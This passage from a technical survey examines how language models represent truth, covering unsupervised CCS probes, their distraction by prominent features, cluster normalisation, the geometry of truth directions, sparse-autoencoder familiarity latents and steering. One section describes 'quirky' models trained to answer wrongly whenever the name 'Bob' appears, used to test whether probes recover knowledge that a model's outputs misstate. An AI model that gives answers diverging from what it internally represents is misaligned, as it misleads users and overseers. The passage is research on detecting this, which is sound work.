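and the readout is $h(q)$. For example, let the property be having an odd number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats reptiles?" has 15, so this probe answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Both answers are wrong, and the loss is zero.

A second theorem covers probes with scores between 0 and 1. Replacing both scores in a pair, $a$ and $b$, with $1 - a$ and $1 - b$ changes $a + b - 1$ to $1 - a - b$. The consistency loss squares this quantity, so it stays the same. The corrected confidence loss doesn't change either, but the probe's answer switches between "yes" and "no". By replacing the scores only for the questions whose answers we want to switch, we can turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with the same loss.

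The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds. In their main experiments, they used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and trained 50 CCS probes in each setting, each from a different random starting point. They also applied two standard methods to the differences between the halves. Principal component analysis kept only the top direction of variation, and k-means sorted the differences into two clusters.

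In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" to half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised probes had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to chance. The two standard methods instead identified which word had been added, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the label at the end matches the word used earlier, rather than represent her opinion. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which makes her opinion the expected answer.

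Another experiment conveyed Alice's opinion indirectly. Alice sorted texts by topic and deliberately gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on these texts. However, the prompt ended with a line of the form "Alice says 'Choice 1'". If Alice would say that, the line is true even though the choice is wrong, so these probes may have been assessing the sentence correctly. This is still a problem for CCS, because its consistency rule cannot determine whether a probe should judge Alice's choice or the statement that she made it.

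Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. CCS failed because other features were more prominent. Levinstein and Herrmann had similarly argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same problem, because representing many people's beliefs helps a model predict text by many writers. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

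They also found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, and concluded that the consistency rule probably contributes little. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show that principal component analysis also rewards consistency. If the halves score $a$ and $b$ along a direction, their squared difference is

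$$(a - b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab.$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, so they reflect confidence. The last term is positive when the scores have opposite signs, so it reflects consistency. Two methods that both reward confidence and consistency should often agree.

### Removing the distractions

It is not obvious how "Banana" could mislead CCS at all, since the word appears in both halves of a pair. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model also represents combinations of features, such as the word together with the label before it. Suppose one direction is positive for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and negative for the other two combinations. The table gives made-up scores, first for the half labelled "positive" and then for the half labelled "negative":

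| Review | Added word | Truth direction | Combination direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 and −1 | 2 and −2 |
| negative | Banana | −1 and 1 | 2 and −2 |
| positive | Shed | 1 and −1 | −2 and 2 |
| negative | Shed | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |

Both directions put the halves at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. The combination direction gives larger scores, so CCS will tend to find it. Ordinary normalisation doesn't prevent this, because each half already averages zero over the four rows.

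Cluster normalisation removes the combination. It averages the two activations in each pair, groups the pairs by this midpoint, and normalises each group separately. The added word is the same in both halves, so it remains in the midpoint and determines the groups. Within the "Banana" group, the halves labelled "positive" all score 2 along the combination direction, so subtracting their average leaves zero. Their scores along the truth direction already average zero, so the subtraction doesn't change them.

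Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments with Mistral-7B and several other models. The table shows the average accuracy of CCS probes on Mistral-7B. The last two rows come from a set of claims that includes common misconceptions. The "professor" prompt introduces the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who is told to research each claim carefully.

| Test | CCS, ordinary normalisation | CCS, cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
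|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Claims, "professor" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Cluster normalisation recovers much of the accuracy lost to distracting features, but it doesn't make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't separate what the model knows from what a character knows. They also found weaker distraction overall than Farquhar and colleagues did, and could not reproduce the experiment on Alice's dislike of companies in any of three models.

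The method assumes that the midpoint of a pair carries no information about truth. If a model has separate features for "true" and "false", this assumption is wrong for gaps and gluts, the cases that matter most. In the example with two features at right angles, the midpoint before normalisation is (½, ½) for a claim with evidence on one side only, (0, 0) for a gap and (1, 1) for a glut. Clustering could put these in three groups, and normalising each group separately would then erase the difference between a gap and a glut.

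Fry and colleagues changed the training target instead. Their loss rewards a large distance between the two halves of each contrast pair and penalises midpoints far from zero, with a weight $\lambda$ balancing the two terms. It averaged 75.6% accuracy on five datasets, compared with 71.0% for CCS and 73.1% for principal component analysis. They used labels to choose $\lambda$, which gave the new loss an advantage in this comparison. Random directions scored 63.9%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, partly because each probe could take whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy. CCS improved on random directions by only about 7 points. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs rather than its particular loss.

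### Models trained to answer wrongly

Burns and colleagues designed CCS for cases in which a model's answers are unreliable. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues created such cases by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In Bob's arithmetic, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. They trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

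They trained most of the probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where a useful probe should give the correct answer instead of Bob's. They compared each probe's AUROC with a floor and a ceiling. The floor, which averaged 0.53, was the AUROC of a probe that had learned Bob's answers. The ceiling, which averaged 0.87, was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. A probe that recovers half of the gap between them has an AUROC of about 0.70.

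| Probe on contrast pairs | Training questions | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.75 |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 0.72 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| Principal component analysis | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 |
| CCS | all questions | 0.15 |
| Principal component analysis | all questions | 0.36 |

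In the last two rows, the unsupervised methods were trained as intended, on all the questions, including hard ones without trusted answers. They did much worse than when trained only on easy questions, which people could have labeled. As Mallen and colleagues conclude, the methods gain no direct benefit from working without labels.

CCS was also sensitive to variety in the text. With Mistral-7B, it recovered 0.67 of the gap when all the questions used one template and −0.01 when they used a mixture of templates. Putting the varied text inside a standard frame, which ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, raised the second figure to 0.52. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 with the mixture.

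Unsupervised probes that worked well on Alice's easy questions nearly always worked on Bob's hard ones too. Some supervised probes, especially in later layers, did well on Alice's questions but then reproduced Bob's errors. The results suggest that an unsupervised probe is less likely to learn what the model will answer instead of what is true, though it is also less accurate to begin with.

### Methods that keep, relax or replace the rule

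Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, keep both CCS losses but examine the scores more closely after training. They pair a safe statement with a harmful one that conflicts with it, and answer each "Yes" and "No". If the safe statement has scores $a^+$ and $a^-$ and the harmful one has $b^+$ and $b^-$, their contradiction index is

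$$a^+b^+ + a^-b^-.$$

The first term is high when the probe's scores mark both statements as true, and the second is high when they mark both as false. If all four scores are 0.9, the index is 1.62, and if all four are 0.1, it is 0.02. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 for the safe statement and 0.1 and 0.9 for the harmful one, it is 0.18. Unlike the averaged readout, the index can therefore distinguish a glut from a gap, but the probe's training penalises both.

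Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models. Some models had separated safe from harmful statements, and replacing "not" with a meaningless marker worsened their scores but not those of the other models. This suggests that in the models that had separated them, the probe was responding to the meaning of "not". However, the experiment measures harmfulness, and some of its pairs are not negations. For example, "Women are too emotional to lead" conflicts with "Women are effective leaders in many fields", but both could be false.

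Schouten and Bloem tested how much each loss contributes. They trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with one loss at a time, using the corrected confidence loss. The table gives the average accuracy over 30 random starts:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| City locations | 99% | 98% | 70% |
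| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Dropping the consistency loss made little difference on most datasets, while dropping the confidence loss ruined the probes. This is because activations hardly vary along many directions, and a probe along one of these scores both halves of a contrast pair close to zero, which satisfies the consistency rule but is uninformative. The confidence loss favours directions with more variation, and truth is often among the strongest of these in well-made contrast pairs. When it isn't, CCS easily picks up other features instead.

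They therefore propose a relative version of the rule, in which the sum of the two halves should be small compared with how much the halves vary. The simplest form of their method multiplies the two halves' scores along a direction, adds up these products over all the pairs, and chooses the direction with the most negative total. A pair that scores 3 and −2 contributes −6, while one that scores 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.01, so large scores that are roughly opposite count for more than tiny scores that are exactly opposite. The calculation has an exact solution, so the result does not depend on random starts. The method's accuracy matched that of CCS where CCS was reliable and otherwise usually fell between CCS's best and worst runs.

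The solution also ranks the other directions. For a dataset about the likely causes and effects of events, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and its accuracy was close to chance. The next direction identified the correct answer 70% of the time. When Schouten and Bloem included both affirmative and negated statements about cities, the top three directions represented truth, the truth of the statement without its "not", and polarity (whether the statement was negated). This agrees with Bürger and colleagues' finding that truth and polarity share a subspace.

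Even this relaxed rule favors directions that put the two halves of a pair on opposite sides of zero. Gaps and gluts would put both halves on the same side, so the product of their values would be positive. A direction that distinguished gaps from gluts would therefore rank at the opposite end, along with directions for topic, sentence length and everything else the two halves share.

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that improve the overall score. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

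For mathematics problems and questions about misconceptions, ICM adds only the rule that two different answers cannot both be true. This rule forbids gluts but allows both answers to be false, which makes sense when a question has many wrong answers. For comparisons between two responses, Wen and colleagues' worked example also rules out gaps, because it gives "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" opposite labels.

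| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Questions about misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better response | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM did much better than CCS, even though Wen and colleagues reported the best CCS result from any layer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency rule, because ICM retrains the whole model while CCS fits a single direction. Their ablation, which removed the rule from ICM, is more informative. Without the rule, ICM did only moderately worse on misconceptions, but when choosing the better response it almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of ICM's success to the labels' predictability.

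Predictability also has the same weakness as prominence. ICM did no better than guessing when the correct answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, a preference the model could not have learned beforehand. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why success depends on what the model already represents. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that are easy to compress under the model's prior, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when that prior is close to the process that generated the data.

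Easy datasets may also have exaggerated how well such methods work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, note that test sets often have equal numbers of true and false examples, only questions the model can give a well-defined answer to, and no feature more prominent than truth. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested a range of unsupervised methods, along with methods that train on easy questions and test on hard ones. None performed reliably on any of the three challenges, and combining methods only partly helped. A gap or a glut would appear on questions without a well-defined answer, which Burns and colleagues had excluded from the original definition of the problem.

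## What the geometry of activations can and cannot settle

The angle that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found between their "true" and "false" directions does not by itself rule out a single truth axis. A model with a perfect truth axis can produce such an angle if its activations also encode something else, such as whether a name is familiar.

### Three clusters on a plane

Suppose a model's activations have one coordinate for truth and another for unfamiliar names. True statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and statements about invented places at (0, $n$). Truth and falsehood are then exact opposites, and statements about invented places are halfway between them on the truth axis.

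A simple way to find a direction for each class is to take the class average and subtract the average of the other two classes:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true:}\quad & (1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(-1, 0) + (0, n)\right] = \left(\tfrac{3}{2},\ -\tfrac{n}{2}\right)\\
\text{false:}\quad & (-1, 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1, 0) + (0, n)\right] = \left(-\tfrac{3}{2},\ -\tfrac{n}{2}\right)
\end{aligned}$$

The first coordinates are opposite, but the second ones are the same, because both directions have to point away from the invented places. The cosine between the two directions is

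$$\frac{n^2/4 - 9/4}{n^2/4 + 9/4} = \frac{n^2 - 9}{n^2 + 9}.$$

An SVM, which looks for the widest gap between one class and the other two, gives another cosine for the same three points:

| Distance of invented places from the truth axis, $n$ | Cosine, class averages | Cosine, widest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| √3, about 1.73 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 0.47 | −0.92 |

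At $n = 3$, for example, the widest-gap directions are (3, −1) and (−3, −1), which are nearly opposite, while the class averages give directions at right angles. The truth axis is the same in every row, and only the position of the third class and the fitting method change.

When $n$ is √3, the three clusters are equally far apart and the cosine is −0.5, which is roughly what sAwMIL's effective rank implies. Any three equally distant clusters give this cosine, including clusters of sentences about cats, dogs and fish. These figures show that a probe can find non-opposite directions even in a model that encodes truth and falsehood on one axis. They do not predict what a given probe will find, because real clusters are spread out and real probes tolerate some errors.

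A third direction also does not imply a third independent feature. If we compute the directions from class averages, the "neither" direction is (0, $n$), which is the negative of the sum of the other two. This relation holds wherever the three clusters are, because three points always lie in a plane.

The uninformative tokens among sAwMIL's negative examples can add another component that the "true" and "false" directions share. In a version of the example without the invented places, the second coordinate represents whether a token completes a claim. True claims lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and uninformative tokens at (0, −1.5). If uninformative tokens make up four fifths of each probe's negative examples, subtracting the average negative example from the average positive one gives (1.2, 1.2) for "true" and (−1.2, 1.2) for "false". These directions are at right angles, even though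 the data contain no third class of statement.

The angle can also make two separate features look like one axis, the reverse of the earlier case, in which a single truth axis gave a cosine of 0. Suppose a model has separate features for support and for contradiction, so that true claims lie at (1, 0), false ones at (0, 1), gaps at (0, 0) and gluts at (1, 1). If the data contain all four kinds in equal numbers, the average of everything except true claims is (⅓, ⅔), and the "true" direction is (1, 0) minus that average, or (⅔, −⅔). The "false" direction, calculated the same way, is (−⅔, ⅔), so the cosine between them is −1.

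### Two coordinate systems for the same plane

Even if activations for different claims spread over a plane, we still have to decide what its two dimensions represent. They could be evidence for a claim, $a$, and evidence against it, $b$, as in a bilattice. They could also be truth, $t = a - b$, and information, $i = a + b$.

| Claim | Evidence for and against, $(a, b)$ | Truth and information, $(t, i)$ |
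|---|---|---|
| true | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| false | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| gap | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| glut | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

The pairs $(a, b)$ and $(t, i)$ determine each other, since $a = (i + t)/2$ and $b = (i - t)/2$. Any linear probe can therefore use either pair. A probe that computes $3a - b$ gives the same scores as one that computes $2t + i$. If $a$ and $b$ have equal scales and lie at right angles, so do $t$ and $i$. Neither a probe's accuracy, nor the number of dimensions, nor a right angle between two directions can show which pair the model uses.

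Geometry can still show that one truth score is not enough to describe a model's assessment of statements. It would show this if gaps (neither true nor false) and gluts (both true and false) occupied different places after researchers had matched the statements for topic, wording and familiarity of names. Finding that true, false and "neither" statements form a triangle is weaker evidence, because the third corner may reflect something other than the assessment, such as an invented name.

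To choose between the two coordinate systems, researchers need evidence about how the network computes. If the model tracks support and contradiction separately, one part of the network might respond to evidence for a claim regardless of the evidence against it, and another part might do the reverse. Damaging the first part would then impair the model's ability to register support but not contradiction. If the model uses truth and information instead, some part should respond equally to a well-supported claim and a well-refuted one, because both carry the same amount of information. Neurons could provide this evidence because they apply a non-linear function to particular directions. If many neurons respond to $a$ alone or $b$ alone, and few respond to $t$ or $i$, then $a$ and $b$ describe the computation better.

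### Opposed latents

Sparse autoencoders may offer a way to find the coordinates a model uses. They approximate each of the model's activations as a sum of a few latents from a dictionary of many thousands. Each latent has a fixed direction and a strength that is zero or positive. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few latents active at once.

An autoencoder's latents cannot be negative, so it needs two of them to represent one signed axis. A truth score of 0.7 becomes an activation of 0.7 on a latent that points towards "true", and a score of −0.7 becomes an activation of 0.7 on a latent that points towards "false". Finding one latent for true statements and another for false ones would therefore not be evidence against a single axis.

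*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports many opposed pairs of this kind. The researchers studied dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Each latent has one direction that detects it and another that writes it back. For each latent, the researchers looked for a partner with nearly opposite directions for both, meaning that both cosines were close to −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had an almost exactly opposite partner. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and with a different type of autoencoder.

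The pairs seem to reflect the model rather than a quirk of how the autoencoder was trained. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of the activations that the dense latents covered and trained a new autoencoder on the rest, it learned very few dense latents. Removing the part covered by an equally large set of ordinary latents did not have this effect.

Some pairs track a single quantity. For example, the combined activation of one pair in Gemma 2 2B correlates strongly with how uncertain the model is about the next token. In other pairs, the two latents respond to things that are not opposites in any ordinary sense. In one text, the two latents of a pair at layer 12 were active on facts about a casino and on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents were active on healthcare and on a press conference.

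Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each end of such pairs and asked another language model which topic the new text resembled. For the casino pair, the second model's answers were unsure in 4% of cases when the comparison examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these lines represent whichever ideas are active in the current text, though they can't rule out that the lines represent a general property that is hard to interpret. If their suggestion is right, the two ends of one line can represent separate ideas, and those ideas can change with context.

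Superposition is one reason a network might put separate features for "true" and "false" on such a line. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that rarely occurred together ended up pointing in opposite directions. Suppose that each of two features is present in 5% of inputs, always at strength 1, and that they occur together in 0.25%. If they point in opposite directions on one line, they cancel only when they occur together, so the average squared error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. The dimension this saves can hold another feature that would otherwise be lost. Leaving out a feature present in 5% of inputs would add an error of about 0.05, ten times the error from sharing a line.

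The calculation changes if gluts are common. If the two features occur together in 4% of inputs, sharing a line incurs a penalty of 0.08, and giving each feature its own dimension becomes worthwhile. The angle between "true" and "false" may therefore depend on how often a model's inputs contain conflicting evidence and how many dimensions are available, even if the network always computes the two features separately.

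Latents at right angles would be ambiguous too, because an autoencoder could find separate directions for truth and falsehood in a model that does not compute them separately. Suppose a model computes truth and information as two coordinates, with known truths at (1, 1), known falsehoods at (−1, 1) and claims on which it has no information at (0, 0). An autoencoder with latents for truth, untruth and information would need two active latents for every known claim. With one latent along (1, 1) and another along (−1, 1), it would need only one. Training rewards fewer active latents, so it would favour the second set, in which the "true" and "false" latents are at right angles.

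### Latents for known and unknown names

The calculation with three clusters assumed that models have a signal for familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find one in Gemma 2. They asked the model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

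Ferrando and colleagues then compared how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names. They ranked the latents by their smallest difference across categories, which ruled out latents that worked only for films. The top "known" latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*. The top "unknown" latent was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*. It was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, which suggests that it responds to real but unfamiliar names as well as invented ones.

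These latents respond to a name before the sentence has claimed anything about it. The question "When was the player LeBron James born?" makes no claim that evidence could support or refute, so the signal cannot be the information coordinate $i$, which measures the evidence about a particular claim. A model could recognise LeBron James without knowing his shoe size. A "neither" probe trained on invented names could rely entirely on this name signal, as the three-cluster example assumes.

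It is less clear whether familiarity itself has one axis or two features. Ferrando and colleagues' best latents for known and unknown names come from different layers, 13 and 15, so the angle between them does not directly test this. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026), the "known" latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.745 for the "unknown" latent.

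The results in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) fit a single signed axis. When activations in Gemma-4-12B were moved towards the unfamiliar end of one direction, the model declined to answer 100% of questions about well-known names, up from 24%. Moving them the other way lowered the share it declined for unknown names from 73% to zero.

Brzezinka also trained familiarity probes on the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. In Bielik-11B, a model trained largely on Polish, real names tended to score higher the more popular they were on Polish Wikipedia (rank correlation 0.57). In Gemma-4-12B, the probe could tell real names from invented ones but hardly distinguished famous names from obscure ones (rank correlation 0.09). A "neither" probe that relied on a signal like Gemma's would reject invented medicines and accept obscure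 real ones, as sAwMIL did in other models.

### Whether the model uses these latents

A latent can track familiarity without the model using it in its computation. Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the model uses the "unknown" latent by steering. When they added large amounts of it, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined almost every question about unknown names. Che and Li also found a strong effect, with the model declining 79% of 400 questions, up from 33%, but only when they pushed the latent far beyond the values it takes in ordinary text. When they set it near the top of its ordinary range, the increase was only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

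Che and Li also swapped feature values between matched questions. "Installation" copies a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name, and measures how much of the usual difference in declining to answer appears. "Removal" does the reverse and measures how much of the difference disappears. A score of 1 means the swap accounts for the whole difference. To check the method, they applied the same test to a set of 147 latents that track whether a subject is singular or plural.

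| Representation | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| "Known" latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Difference in means, known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Difference in means, known and unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Singular and plural latents | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A set of latents can pass this test, as the grammar latents do, but the two familiarity latents do not pass it because none of their four effects is clearly different from zero. The difference-in-means direction in the same model does better on both measures, so Gemma seems to use familiarity in some form that neither latent captures on its own.

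Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole activation from the common name to the alias recovered almost all of this improvement, but copying only the value of the "known" latent recovered none of it.

In Llama, installing the direction's value reproduced most of the behaviour, but removing it barely changed the behaviour. Che and Li suggest that other parts of the network may compensate for the missing signal. So even if researchers found a direction for "support" and removing it didn't change a model's judgements, the model might still use it.

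The same test could help to choose between the coordinate systems for truth. Researchers could replace an unfamiliar claim's value for evidence in favour with that of a well-supported claim, leave its value for evidence against unchanged, and check whether the model processes the result like a naturally occurring supported claim. Success would show that the direction encodes support, but not that the model uses this pair of coordinates rather than $t$ and $i$, since adding one unit to $a$ alone is the same change as adding one unit to both $t$ and $i$. Researchers would still need to find a part of the network that writes or reads one coordinate separately.

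### Moving the boundary

To examine statements that are neither true nor false, Dies and colleagues trained sAwMIL's "true" probe on the activations of 16 models. They then relabelled one group of other statements as true, retrained the probe and measured how far its boundary moved. Each model's activations stayed the same.

One group contained the statements about invented names. Another contained statements from well-known fiction, including the claim that Smallville, Superman's home town, is in Kansas. A third contained random points instead of activations from real sentences. The table shows each group's distance from the true statements and how many of the probe's verdicts changed after the relabelling. The distance is how far, on average, the activations in one group would have to move to match those in the other.

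| Group | Distance: cities | Distance: medicine | Distance: words | Changed: cities | Changed: medicine | Changed: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 | – | – | – |
| Invented names | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 5% | 12% | 41% |
| Fiction | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 | 1% | 1% | 8–9% |
| Random points | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 3% | 4% | 7% |

Relabelling the statements about invented names also rotated the boundary most, in some models by nearly 90 degrees for word definitions. Dies and colleagues attribute this to familiarity. In their explanation, Smallville appears many times in the training data, so models represent statements about it as a distinct group, while statements about invented names resemble facts but have no support in the training data. The wording of the sentences does not explain the result, because short sequences of letters or words have almost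 the same frequencies in the invented statements as in the true and false ones. Those frequencies differ in the fictional statements.

The results could also follow from distance alone. Suppose again that the true and false statements are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the relabelled group is at (0, $n$). When $n$ is at least 1, the relabelling changes the widest-gap direction from ($n$, −1) to ($n$, 1). The boundary turns by about 37 degrees if $n$ is 3 but only 11 degrees if $n$ is 10, because a small tilt is enough to move a distant group to the other side. The fictional statements are much farther away than the invented ones, so relabelling them should turn the boundary less even if familiarity plays no part.

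The random points support this explanation. They come from no text, so they are at least as unfamiliar as the invented names, yet they changed far fewer verdicts. Distance doesn't explain everything, though. Relative to the gap between true and false, the invented names are farther away for word definitions than for cities, so the boundary should turn less for definitions, but it turned more. True and false definitions lie so close together that the data may hardly constrain the boundary between them, so a small change in the labels could move it a long way.

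The result of this experiment is also closely related to the angle between the "true" and "false" directions. With three groups, relabelling "neither" as true produces a probe for "true or neither" against "false", which is the "false" probe with its sign reversed. If the probes are computed from class averages, the cosine between the original and new directions is $(9 - n^2)/(9 + n^2)$, the negative of the earlier formula. The boundary therefore does not turn if "true" and "false" are opposite, and turns by 90 degrees if they are at right angles. Further groups in the training data make the match approximate, but a large rotation is still mostly another measurement of the same triangle, so it does not provide independent evidence that truth and falsehood are separate features.

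The distances give a rough idea of the triangle's shape. If they were distances between cluster centres, and the invented statements lay equally far from the true and false ones, $n$ would be about 2.7 for cities, 2.9 for medicine and 4.6 for words. The class averages would then give cosines of about −0.10, −0.05 and 0.40. None of these is close to −1, even though the calculation assumes a perfect truth axis in all three subjects.

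### Contradictions and paradoxes

Statements containing invented names are candidates for gaps. Gluts are harder to find because few factual statements have strong evidence on both sides. Contradictions and paradoxes are obvious candidates, and in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) recorded how Gemma 3 4B represents them.

Lee started with 17 philosophical cases, including "This sentence is false", an object that is entirely red and not red, and a ship whose planks have all been replaced. Each case had three rewordings and a similar but coherent statement, for a total of 85 prompts. For the red object, the coherent statement described one that is red on one side and not on the other. The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and Lee recorded its activations just before it answered.

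The model chose the expected label for 47 of the 85 prompts. It labelled 58 of them paradoxes, including 12 of the 24 contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent statements. A linear probe was better at telling coherent statements from the rest. At layer 18, its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups, was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.54 for a classifier that used only prompt length. Lee kept the five versions of each case together in either the training or the test data, so the probe's accuracy could not come from training on other versions of the test cases.

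The design makes it hard to say what the probe detected. Every coherent statement was a control that Lee had written to resemble a puzzle, and every original puzzle and rewording belonged to the other classes, so the probe may have learned to tell famous puzzles from ordinary sentences. Classifiers based only on words and letters did no better than chance, which rules out the simplest shortcuts but not this one.

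The study's plots also show that a picture of activations can mislead. At layer 12, a single direction accounted for 92% of the variation among the 85 activations. This direction almost perfectly matched the length of the activation vector, though it could be mistaken for one dominant axis of coherence. After Lee scaled all the vectors to the same length, the leading direction accounted for only 26%. The four classes did not form separate clusters at any of the layers Lee plotted, and the contradictions overlapped with the underdetermined cases, which are the nearest thing in the data to gaps.

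Even a clean separation would have been indirect evidence about gluts, which are sentences that are both true and false. A model can represent "the object is red and not red" as plainly false with just a low truth score, and a claim with good evidence on both sides can be coherent. The liar sentence is a better candidate, since some logicians hold that it is both true and false. Others hold that it is neither, so a study that found a special activation for it would still have to establish which of these the model had represented.

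## What steering experiments show about the two poles

The geometry of activations does not settle whether a model represents support for a claim separately from evidence against it. Steering can test this more directly, because an experimenter could change one kind of evidence alone and see how the model's answer changes. But most steering experiments change both kinds at once.

### What each view predicts

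In the earlier example with separate features, true statements were at (1, 0) and false ones at (0, 1), so the difference-in-means direction is (1, −1). Adding it to a false statement gives (1, 0), and subtracting it from a true statement gives (0, 1). These effects are exactly opposite, as they would be on a single truth axis, so this common experiment can't distinguish separate features from a single axis.

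Changing one feature at a time could test whether a model encodes truth and falsehood separately. If it does, a true statement can be written as (1, 0), where the first number is the strength of "true" and the second is the strength of "false". Adding (0, 1) gives (1, 1), a glut, in which the statement is represented as both true and false. Subtracting (1, 0) from the original gives (0, 0), a gap, in which it is represented as neither. On a single axis, raising "false" and lowering "true" are the same operation, and both only make the statement less true.

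| View | Add or subtract the truth vector | Raise "false" in a true statement | Lower "true" in a true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single truth axis | opposite effects | moves towards false | moves towards false |
| Truth axis plus negation axis | opposite effects along the general direction; along the polarity-dependent one, each effect reverses for negated statements | moves towards false | moves towards false |
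| Separate features | opposite effects, if the vector changes both features | "both" | "neither" |
| Encoding depends on context | opposite effects where the vector was found, perhaps weaker or reversed elsewhere | varies with context | varies with context |

A forced choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE" could hide whether the model treats a statement as both true and false (a glut), as neither (a gap), or as halfway along a single axis, because it might split its probability evenly between the two words in all three cases. Separate prompts to verify and to refute a claim, like those of Allen and colleagues, would give different answers for a glut and a gap, but a single score near the middle can also produce either pattern.

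### Pushing statements both ways

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, an early example of truth steering that shifts a model's activations along "truthful" directions. Adarsh and colleagues credit the method with significantly improving truthfulness, but this improvement doesn't show what shifting activations in the opposite direction would do.

Marks and Tegmark gave models prompts containing Spanish translations already labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a new translation to label. They added a truth vector to the activations of false statements, over the last word and the punctuation after it, and subtracted the vector from those of true statements. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same probe score as the average activation for true statements.

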